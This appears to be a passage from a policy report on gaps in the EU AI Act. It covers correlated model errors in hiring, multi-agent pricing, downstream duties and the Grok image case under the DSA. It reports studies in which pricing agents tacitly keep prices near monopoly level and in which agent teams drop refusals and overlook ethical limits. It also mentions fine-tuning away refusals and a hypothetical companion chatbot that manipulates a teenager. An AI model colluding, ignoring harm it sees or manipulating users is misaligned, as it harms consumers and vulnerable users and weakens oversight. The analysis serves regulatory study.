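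It would not help with incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old test runs, and outsiders revealed the RubyGems case. An evaluation of a single agent might also have missed the July incident, in which hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone acted together.

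## Many agents and many users of one model: interaction and correlated failure

The agents in the Hugging Face break-in all came from OpenAI, which could at least have tested them as a group. Nobody can do this when products from different companies affect each other, or when many companies make the same mistake at once. Such failures can arise in three ways.

One risk comes from interaction between agents. Suppose two hotels on the same street let AI agents set their room prices, one running on a Google model and the other on an Anthropic model. Whenever one agent cuts its price, the other follows and both hotels earn less, so the agents settle on high prices. Guests pay more, although the hotels never agreed on prices.

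Failures can also be correlated because many users rely on the same model. For example, if ten employers use recruitment tools built on the same Mistral AI model, and that model wrongly marks down applicants with a gap in their CV, a good applicant who took two years off to care for a parent could be rejected by all ten.

The last is similarity between models. Each of the ten employers uses a model from a different developer, but the models learned from much the same web pages and went through similar training, so all ten mark the applicant down.

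### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose each of the ten employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is:

0.1^10 = 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion

If all ten employers rely on one model and it makes the same errors for each, the chance is one in ten. The table shows both cases for 1,000 good applicants who each apply to all ten.

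| Wrong rejections per applicant | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 applicants | 900 applicants |
| One | 387 | 0 |
| Two | 194 | 0 |
| Three | 57 | 0 |
| Four to nine | 13 | 0 |
| All ten | Practically 0 | 100 |

In both cases, each employer wrongly rejects about 100 applicants, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find the same 10% error rate. Most applicants do better with the shared model, because 900 of them are never wrongly rejected, but every employer wrongly rejects the other 100.

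Models that are merely similar can come close to this result. Suppose all ten models reject the same 5% of good applicants because they misread something in those applicants' CVs, and each model also makes independent errors that bring the share of good applicants it rejects to 10%. All ten then reject about one good applicant in twenty, 500 million times as many as if all their errors were independent.

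### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which lets one disease destroy all of it. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each employer and still leave society worse off when all employers use it. Later work suggested that models built from the same components or data fail in similar ways. For many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual people, so accuracy does not always require such similarity.

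*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 language models and measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

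Twenty models then scored 60 CVs against job descriptions, and simulated employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected model, around 20% got none. Some of these people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. But it suggests that when employers buy models from different suppliers, applicants get less of a second chance than one might expect.

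*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) studied ten newer open models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral AI. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented job applicants. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted this applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If an independent coin toss decided which applicant each model favored, about 1% of applicants would be excluded.

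The rate was 5.6% for the "base" versions of the models, which had only been trained to predict text, and 17.3% for the finished versions. Most of the increase occurred because the finished models gave more weight to qualifications, as employers want, so their decisions matched more often. But the later training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. Testing each model separately would have revealed the age bias in most of them, but not how often they rejected the same people. The profiles were simpler than real CVs, and the data came from the United States.

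A statistical objection weakens some of this evidence. Two models can get the same question wrong because it is hard, rather than because the models are alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. However, their method can also hide real similarity. When they compared only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, because any question that all these models got wrong counted as difficult. It came back when they added other companies' models.

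Ten models may misjudge the applicant with a gap in her CV because they share a flaw or because her CV is hard for any model to judge. The effect on her is the same, but the remedy differs. Using a greater variety of models helps against a shared flaw but does little if the same CVs are hard for every model to judge.

### Is a shared mistake worse than many separate ones?

Raghavan introduced the idea of monoculture with Kleinberg and has since become a critic of it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank applicants. If ten employers each hire one person, ten people get jobs whether the employers use one algorithm or ten. An applicant whom a shared algorithm ranks second everywhere can still get a job, because once the top-ranked applicant has accepted an offer, another employer can hire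 her.

The table above therefore counts wrong rejections, not unemployed people. Kim and colleagues found some support for the critics when they simulated a market in which each employer could fill only one position. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Employers did worse, because the best-qualified applicants were less likely to be hired.

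The objection is sound about the number of jobs, but it doesn't settle who gets them. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, older applicants lost out more often. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a whole group out, whereas a mixture might not. The objection also depends on a fixed number of places. Banks don't have a fixed number of loans or accounts, so a customer whom every bank wrongly refuses doesn't necessarily make room for someone else.

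Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. Their argument supports the Act's approach to shared models. If Mistral AI corrects the flaw in its model, all ten employers benefit, whereas correcting one of ten similarly flawed models from different developers changes little for the applicant.

### Pricing agents from different providers

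The best evidence on interaction between providers comes from simulated markets. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four competing sellers in a market and let a language model set each seller's price for 200 rounds. The models came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each was told to maximise its long-run profit, and none could communicate with the others. Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured profits on a scale where 0 is the level under normal competition and 1 is the level if all four sellers acted as a monopoly.

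| Models setting the four prices | Average score | Runs near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 16 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 17 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 5 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 4 of 20 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 19 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 3 of 20 |

GPT's score is negative because its prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Competition would have produced a price of 1.33 and a monopoly 2.05, but the GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average.

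Google could have learned from its own tests that Gemini tends to keep prices high, but not how Gemini behaves alongside Claude or DeepSeek. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.73, about three times as much as four DeepSeek sellers. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion, since the overall difference between mixed and single-model markets was small enough to be chance. Gemini with Claude scored even higher, but that result is also uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested.

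How companies set up their agents also affects prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two identical DeepSeek agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent had instructions to care only about short-term profit, to 7% when one saw less market data, and to 3% with five sellers. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly reduced prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also reports outcomes ranging from near monopoly to normal competition, depending on the setup. A model provider can test under some of these conditions, but it doesn't know which ones its customers use.

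These are small artificial markets, and Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Some evidence comes from a real market, though it involves older software. Assad and colleagues, whom Lee cites, found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did.

### Teams of agents built on one model

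A provider can study interaction more easily when all the agents use its own model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants on problems based on real cases in which US authorities penalised companies. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news and to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

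The teams met the business goals better but followed Anthropic's rules of conduct less closely. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.9 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because they more often refused to do the work. If one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But a gap of 2.3 points remained when the researchers left out refusals. Agents with a narrow task also tended to overlook ethical limits that applied to the whole project.

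According to *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), agents in a team tend to stick to their assigned task even when they see harm they would have acted on if working alone. Having agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably fix this.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that no study it reviews establishes that the agents were perfectly well-behaved individually. Some apparent teamwork problems may therefore be weaknesses in each agent that a harder individual test would have found. Either way, providers can test teams of agents, and Anthropic's researchers have shown one way to do it.

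### What the Act and the Code say about interaction

Recital 110 of the Act includes interaction and chain reactions among its examples of systemic risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people or other systems. But that duty falls on each system's maker and doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains more detail.

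| Entry in the Code | Example | Role in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | Pricing agents that keep prices high | Possible source of risk |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Two delivery companies' agents that block each other's routes | Possible source of risk |
| Interactions with other AI models or systems | Any of the cases above | Possible source of risk |
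| Number of business users and end users | One model behind many recruitment tools | Possible source of risk |
| Compounding or cascading effects | One bank's agent sells, and others follow | Helps to decide whether a risk is systemic |
| Techniques for safe "ecosystems" of AI agents | Ways to identify the model behind an agent, communication protocols, incident monitoring | Optional safety measure |

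The Code's list of sources of systemic risk does not include the possibility that different companies' models fail in the same way because they are similar. The list is not exhaustive, so a signatory could still consider this problem.

Even the listed entries are only sources of risk, which signatories use to analyse other risks, so signatories don't have to assess interaction as a risk in its own right. If agents might work together to escape human control or attack a power grid, signatories must assess that danger because it falls under loss of control or cyber offence, which are both mandatory. Higher hotel prices would have to qualify through the open route, probably as a risk to economic security.

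The signatory can raise two objections there. The first is that the risk doesn't stem from its model. Google could say that Gemini caused no harm until a competitor's model reacted to it, and Anthropic could say the same about Claude. This objection is weak if a provider's own tests show that its model keeps prices high, but it is harder to dismiss if the problem appears only when models interact.

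The other objection is that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. This objection is strong for price collusion, which Lee observed in cheap models and economists had earlier found in simple learning algorithms. It is weaker for correlated errors, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more mistakes. If that finding holds up despite the criticism by Jo and colleagues, the risk grows with capability, as the marginal reading of the definition requires.

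Many of these models may also fall outside the systemic-risk class. The largest model that Bone and colleagues tested has 35 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of training compute, it would need to be trained on about 48 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Ten such models could dominate recruitment without any of their providers having to assess systemic risk.

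### Who has to assess the joint outcome?

In the hotel example, the Act makes no one responsible for examining both agents together. Google and Anthropic are each responsible for their own model. The companies that sell the pricing software are responsible for their products, but hotel pricing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Each hotel sees its own bookings and its competitor's public prices. Competition authorities could investigate, but EU competition law prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct between companies, and two agents that merely react to each other's prices may involve neither.

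Lee's results also show why it would be difficult to decide afterwards who is responsible. In the mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, whose prices were slightly lower. An authority that looked for the most profitable company would therefore miss the one that did most to raise prices.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the problem to the Act's assumption that lawmakers can draw clear boundaries around a model or system and divide responsibility among companies with distinct roles. A model provider has the technical expertise but can't foresee every risk that arises once a customer connects the model to particular tools and data. The customer knows how it uses the agent but depends on the provider for information about the model. The paper concludes that rules built around individual models or systems will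 probably miss risks that arise when companies deploy agents, and that requiring providers to disclose more information won't be enough.

Hacker and colleagues likewise count interaction between agents among the systemic risks that the Act overlooks. They cite other scholars who find that, compared with financial regulation, the Act's idea of risk still focuses on individual companies and products rather than the whole system.

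This criticism fits the hotel example better than the shared recruitment model, which has one provider that can correct it. That provider may not know how many applicants the model affects or whether they have alternatives.

### How EU financial law deals with shared suppliers

EU financial law has a procedure for finding out when many companies depend on the same supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to identify suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. The authorities consider how many important institutions rely on a supplier, for which functions, and how easily those institutions could replace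 it.

One of the authorities then oversees each critical supplier directly. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial companies to stop using that supplier.

The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI, but it did include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop general-purpose models and sell access to models through the cloud. DORA therefore covers some model providers, but as suppliers of computing services and not because of what their models can do. A specialist AI company could join the list if enough banks came to depend on it.

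DORA would still be a poor fit for correlated errors, because it mainly covers whether technology keeps working and remains secure. Supervisors would have a clear reason to act if a model that forty banks use to assess loan applications went offline. But if it kept running and wrongly refused the same customers at all forty, every system would appear to be working normally. DORA also covers dependence on a common supplier, but those rules would not reveal a flaw shared by ten different models.

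The register is still the part most worth copying, because the AI Office knows which companies provide the most advanced models, but the Act gives it no comparable record of which employers, banks or hotels use them.

### Could the AI Office insist on joint assessment?

Defenders of the Code can reply that it already provides ways to deal with these risks. Signatories must write risk scenarios, test their models in realistic conditions and take into account relevant information from the AI Office. If the Office sent every signatory Lee's results and asked how its model behaves alongside competitors' models, the signatories could hardly ignore the question. The Code also requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

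The reply is convincing for teams of agents that use one provider's model, and partly convincing for agents from different providers, because anyone can buy access to most models. Lee, a single researcher at a South Korean university, tested four companies' models together, so Google and Anthropic can do the same. A provider may also be able to reduce the problem on its own. In Lee's experiment, Gemini opened at a price of 3.00 in every run, far above the monopoly price, and Google could train it not to.

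It is less convincing when the evidence comes from actual use. Signatories don't have to monitor their models in customers' products, and none has a right to see a competitor's data. Competing providers would also have to be careful about exchanging information on their customers' prices. The AI Office can compare the reports it receives, but if the companies used different tests, it won't be able to tell from them whether the models fail on the same people.

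The AI Office would do better to measure the similarity between models itself. Bone and colleagues recommend that a central regulator use standard audits to measure how closely different companies' biases match. This need not be expensive, because researchers can measure shared errors with the same data they use to test models individually, as Kim and colleagues point out. The Office could give every signatory's model the same thousand CVs and count the applicants whom all of them reject. It has the power to evaluate models when it investigates systemic risks, although a provider might argue that an error shared with its competitors is not a risk of its own model. The result would show how alike the models are, but the Office would still need to know which employers use them to estimate how many real applicants are left without an alternative employer.

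## Two products built on one model: what the Act asks downstream

The AI Office doesn't know who uses each model, so the Act relies largely on the companies that build and use AI products to deal with harms from those products. Their duties depend on the product. Two hypothetical products illustrate this. Small firms built both on the same Mistral AI model, which is in the systemic-risk class because its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One is the recruitment tool that the supermarket chain uses to rank applicants. The other is a companion chatbot with five million users, who tell it about their day, their worries and their relationships.

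### The recruitment tool

Recruitment software is high-risk, so the software company must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 before it sells the tool. It must:

- look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life, and reduce them;
- check its training and test data for gaps and possible bias;
- document how the tool works and make it keep logs;
- give employers instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known risks;
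- design the tool so that a person can understand its rankings and overrule them;
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

The company checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the tool. The company must also register the tool in an EU database, monitor it after sale, and report serious incidents to a national authority.

The supermarket chain has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask what part the tool played in the decision.

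These rules apply where the harm occurs, but the software company can't inspect Mistral AI's training data and depends on what Mistral AI tells it. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum Mistral AI must disclose: the tasks and products the model is intended for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats of inputs and outputs, the licence, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The list doesn't include known biases or test results, which Mistral AI documents for the authorities instead. The software company could therefore receive everything in Annex XII without learning that the model marks down applicants with certain names.

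Article 53 also requires Mistral AI to give builders a good understanding of the model's limitations, so it could hardly stay silent about a bias it knew of. For high-risk products, Article 25(4) goes further and requires the software company and Mistral AI to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the software company needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this rule, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. A small firm will probably have to accept Mistral AI's standard terms, but it can cite a legal duty when it asks for bias tests.

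An employer can also take on the builder's duties by accident. Suppose a bakery pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them. Under Article 25(1), a company that gives an existing AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Most large providers will probably include that statement in their terms of service. The bakery would then have a provider's duties but no right to this help, and it probably wouldn't know.

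### Who has to assess the effect on fundamental rights

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* of the Act limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The supermarket chain falls into none of these groups, so it doesn't have to assess the tool even if it ranks 100,000 applicants a year.

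A public hospital that used the same tool to hire nurses would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Read literally, the Act would also require one from a private clinic, because *Recital 96* lists healthcare as a public service, along with education, social services and housing. The duty depends on the kind of employer and has little to do with how many applicants could be harmed.

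The hospital must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups of people the tool may affect, the specific risks to them, who will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products. The hospital may rely on an earlier assessment by the software company. But the software company knows only part of what Mistral AI knows about the model, so an assessment can cover everything required and still miss the bias.

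The Omnibus gives authorities and companies two new ways to find such a bias. National equality bodies can obtain documentation on the tool through the market surveillance authority. Model providers and deployers may, under strict safeguards, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. Mistral AI therefore now has a legal basis under the Act for using such data, but the provision expressly creates no obligation to run the tests.

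### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties described so far will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards and of national authorities ready to do the work. The written agreement under Article 25 is also delayed, so for now the software company is entitled only to the information in Article 53 and Annex XII.

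Many tools will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If the software company sells the first copy of its tool before December 2027, the rules apply to the tool only once its design changes significantly. Until that change, the company can keep selling the same version to new customers, who are also exempt. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

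This exception was written for products such as machines, whose design stays the same until the manufacturer changes it. A recruitment tool that sends its requests to Mistral AI's servers can behave differently overnight because Mistral AI has replaced the model, even though the software company has changed nothing. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in the tool's design. A new model should count, since the model does the ranking.

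### The companion chatbot

The chatbot is probably not high-risk, because companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That would change if it inferred users' feelings from their voices or faces, since the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data. Guessing from a text message that someone is sad would not put the chatbot on the list.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required the company to design the chatbot so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The company must also mark AI-generated text, images and audio in a form that software can detect. Companies with chatbots already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. These rules protect people from being fooled, but users can still become dependent on a companion they know is artificial.

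The bans in Article 5 cover every AI system. The European Commission lists harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities among the nine prohibited practices, and both bans have applied since February 2025. A system breaks the ban on manipulation if it uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban on exploitation covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

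Suppose the chatbot tells a lonely fourteen-year-old that it will die if she deletes the app, and she stops going to school to keep it company. That would be a strong case under both bans. The bans are much harder to apply to a chatbot that is always available, agrees with everything and keeps asking one more question. No single message is manipulative, and an authority would have to prove that the whole pattern distorted people's behaviour and did significant harm.

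Other EU laws cover parts of the problem:

- **Data protection.** Users who describe their depression are sharing health data, for which the GDPR sets strict conditions. The company must also assess in advance any data processing that poses a high risk to people.
- **Consumer protection.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive could apply if the chatbot pressures users into renewing a subscription.
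- **Product liability.** The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and medically recognised psychological harm.

Authorities can act quickly under such laws. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and used personal data. But these laws mainly concern how a company treats an individual, and none clearly requires the chatbot company to find out whether its five million users are becoming lonelier.

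### Who would notice a slow harm?

Dependence could harm many people without showing clearly in any one test. Suppose that in an average year 2% of people who don't use the chatbot withdraw from their friends, and that the chatbot raises this to 2.5% among its users. With five million users, that is 25,000 extra people. Researchers who followed 400 users and 400 non-users for a year would expect to find ten cases among the users and eight among the non-users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

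| Who | What they can see | Do they have to look for dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Conversations, hours of use, cancellations | No specific duty |
| Mistral AI | The model's behaviour in tests and, at most, the requests that reach its servers | It must consider the risk but may drop it |
| National authority | Complaints about the chatbot | Only if it suspects a breach |
| AI Office | Mistral AI's reports on the model | It supervises Mistral AI's assessment |
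| Doctors and researchers | Patients and survey answers | No |

Mistral AI formally has the strongest duty. Its assessment must cover risks that stem from the use of its model, and the Code's examples of potential risks to list include risks to public mental health. A signatory that knows of a popular companion product built on its model would find it hard to leave user dependence off the list.

Mistral AI could still exclude the risk at the next step by arguing that people also grow attached to chatbots built on older and smaller models, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. This argument holds only if better memory and more natural conversation don't strengthen attachment. They seem likely to, but Mistral AI would be the first to judge its own evidence.

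Even a conscientious provider would have trouble measuring the harm. Mistral AI could give the model the personality of a devoted companion, let it talk to simulated lonely users and count how often it discourages them from seeing friends. This test is easy to run and would reveal a dangerous tendency, but it would not show how many real people had become dependent, which is also affected by the app's notifications, its price and who downloads it. Mistral AI could require usage statistics in its contract, but the Code does not expressly require it to. If the chatbot company runs a downloaded copy of the model, Mistral AI may not know that the product exists.

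The company that must consider the risk therefore lacks the best data, which another company holds but has no duty to search for signs of dependence.

### When a builder becomes a model provider

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, either small firm would have a model provider's duties if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

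For Mistral AI's model, a third is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters and the software company fine-tunes it on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual formula, this takes:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 5,600 times too little. To cross the line, the company would need 5.6 billion CVs.

If a builder doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. This can be stricter than the normal rule. For example, a builder that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Mistral AI's model would become a provider if it couldn't find or estimate the original figure, but not if it knew the figure.

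A relative threshold makes sense because training on the same data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed limit would treat identical modifications differently. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In an earlier working document, the AI Office had assumed that no existing modification of a systemic-risk model would meet it, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. A builder whose modification of Mistral AI's model did meet the threshold would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for that modification.

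A builder can also become a provider without changing the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model on the EU market and a builder puts the model into an EU product anyway, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider. The builder, even if it is a two-person start-up, could then be responsible for the model's systemic risks.

### Cheap changes that alter the risk

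Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Teaching a model new abilities usually takes a lot of training, but removing its cautious behavior may take very little because the abilities are already there. Suppose the chatbot company trains the model on 50,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, in which the companion never refuses a request and never suggests talking to anyone else. This takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in the recruitment example, but the resulting model could be far more harmful than the original.

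The guidelines leave room to treat this company as a provider, because their test includes a significant change in systemic risk and the compute figure is only indicative. The European Commission's questions and answers are less flexible. They describe modifications above the one-third compute threshold as the specific case in which a company becomes a provider. A small firm would reasonably conclude from them that it is not a provider.

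The responsibility then stays mainly with Mistral AI. The European Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Mistral AI can certainly foresee that some customers will train away a model's refusals, and it can test for this by training them away itself first.

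Mistral AI's control over a fine-tuned version depends on who holds the model. If customers fine-tune it on Mistral AI's servers, Mistral AI can screen their training data and shut down a dangerous version. The guidelines even suggest that Mistral AI might count as the modifier, since control over the model's parameters is an important factor. If customers have downloaded the model, Mistral AI can do little after release. The rule is therefore reasonable for hosted models, but for downloadable ones it puts the duty on Mistral AI instead of the customer, who is better able to act.

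### A blind spot between model and system?

Carey sees a general flaw behind cases like the chatbot. He argues that the Act locates systemic risk in the model, but the risk becomes real only when someone builds the model into a product. Unless that product is high-risk, its maker has little more than transparency duties. A company can therefore put a very powerful model into a product that counts as minimal risk and spread systemic risk without triggering the safeguards meant to contain it. Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents, whose risks depend on the tools and data that customers connect.

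Carey overstates the problem in two ways. He leaves out the bans in Article 5 when he lists the duties that apply to general-purpose systems. He also assumes that any system containing a systemic-risk model carries the model's systemic risk. A shop that uses Mistral AI's model only to sort emails into "delivery" and "refund" has removed almost everything that makes the model dangerous. But his main point still holds, because only the Act's transparency rules and bans distinguish this harmless product from the companion chatbot.

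The boundary between a model and a system is also unclear. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but 43 of models, many of which described a model only as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

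By this distinction, the company changes the model if it fine-tunes its companion chatbot to be clingy, but only the system if it writes "beg the user to stay" into the standing instructions, even though users would notice no difference. Better definitions settle who did what, but they can't by themselves ensure that anyone looks for the harm.

A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. An EU authority could reason the same way about the companion chatbot once it knew of the harm. But dependence is harder to detect, because it appears only when someone compares many users over time, while obscene messages are easy to recognise in a transcript.

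Defenders of the Act can reply that it was not meant to regulate every product twice. A model provider must consider the products that others can be expected to build on its model, and the Act adds stricter rules where a use is dangerous in itself. Carey concedes that more duties for builders could overburden small firms and split risk management among companies that can't coordinate. This is a serious drawback, because if every shop that sorted emails with Mistral AI's model had to assess systemic risk, most would copy a template without learning anything about the risk.

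The reply works well for the recruitment tool, at least from December 2027, because the software company, the employer and Mistral AI each have duties relevant to the same bias. It works poorly for the chatbot. Lawmakers need evidence of harm before they can add new high-risk uses to the list, and the Act doesn't require the chatbot company to collect any.

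## Grok's sexualised images on X: the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Unlike the maker of the companion chatbot, very large online platforms and search engines have a specific duty to find out whether their services harm users. This duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has its own version of "systemic risk". In the winter of 2025–26, the Grok model produced sexualised pictures of real people on X. Grok's developer, xAI, belongs to the same corporate group as X, so the group had duties under both the AI Act and the DSA.

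### Eleven days of image editing

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit photos on the platform by typing an instruction to Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's holiday picture by asking Grok to undress her, and the edited image appeared publicly below the original. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users also had Grok undress children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt.

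The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group based its estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the approximately 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period.

The 23,000 is an extrapolation, although Vergnolle treats it as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. It implies only about 100 such pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone could mean the true total is between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The group also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million pictures may have been legal.

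X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced a few days later that Grok would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothes. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the DSA. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand. The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared.

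### What "systemic risk" means in the DSA

The DSA's extra duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Once the Commission has designated such a service, the company must assess four categories of systemic risk under Article 34:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
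- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must assess these risks at least once a year and before it adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must consider how its algorithms and content moderation contribute to each risk and how people might misuse the service. Before launching Grok's editing feature, X should therefore have estimated how many users would try to undress strangers in photos, how often Grok would comply and how far the pictures would spread.

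Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. For example, X could have blocked edits to photos of real people or checked the results before they appeared in public. Under Article 37, X must pay an independent auditor to examine its compliance every year.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to a platform's data for research on systemic risks in the EU. For instance, a university team could apply for figures on how many editing requests Grok refused. Companies must also publish their risk assessments and audit reports, although they may remove confidential parts.

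| | AI Act: Article 55 and the Code | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | 45 million average monthly users in the EU, followed by designation |
| What the company assesses | A model | A service and its related systems |
| Harms | Four mandatory risks, plus others the company judges to be systemic | Four broad categories, all mandatory |
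| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced models? | Yes | No |
| Outside scrutiny | External evaluators; reports to the AI Office | Annual audits, public reports and data access for researchers |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

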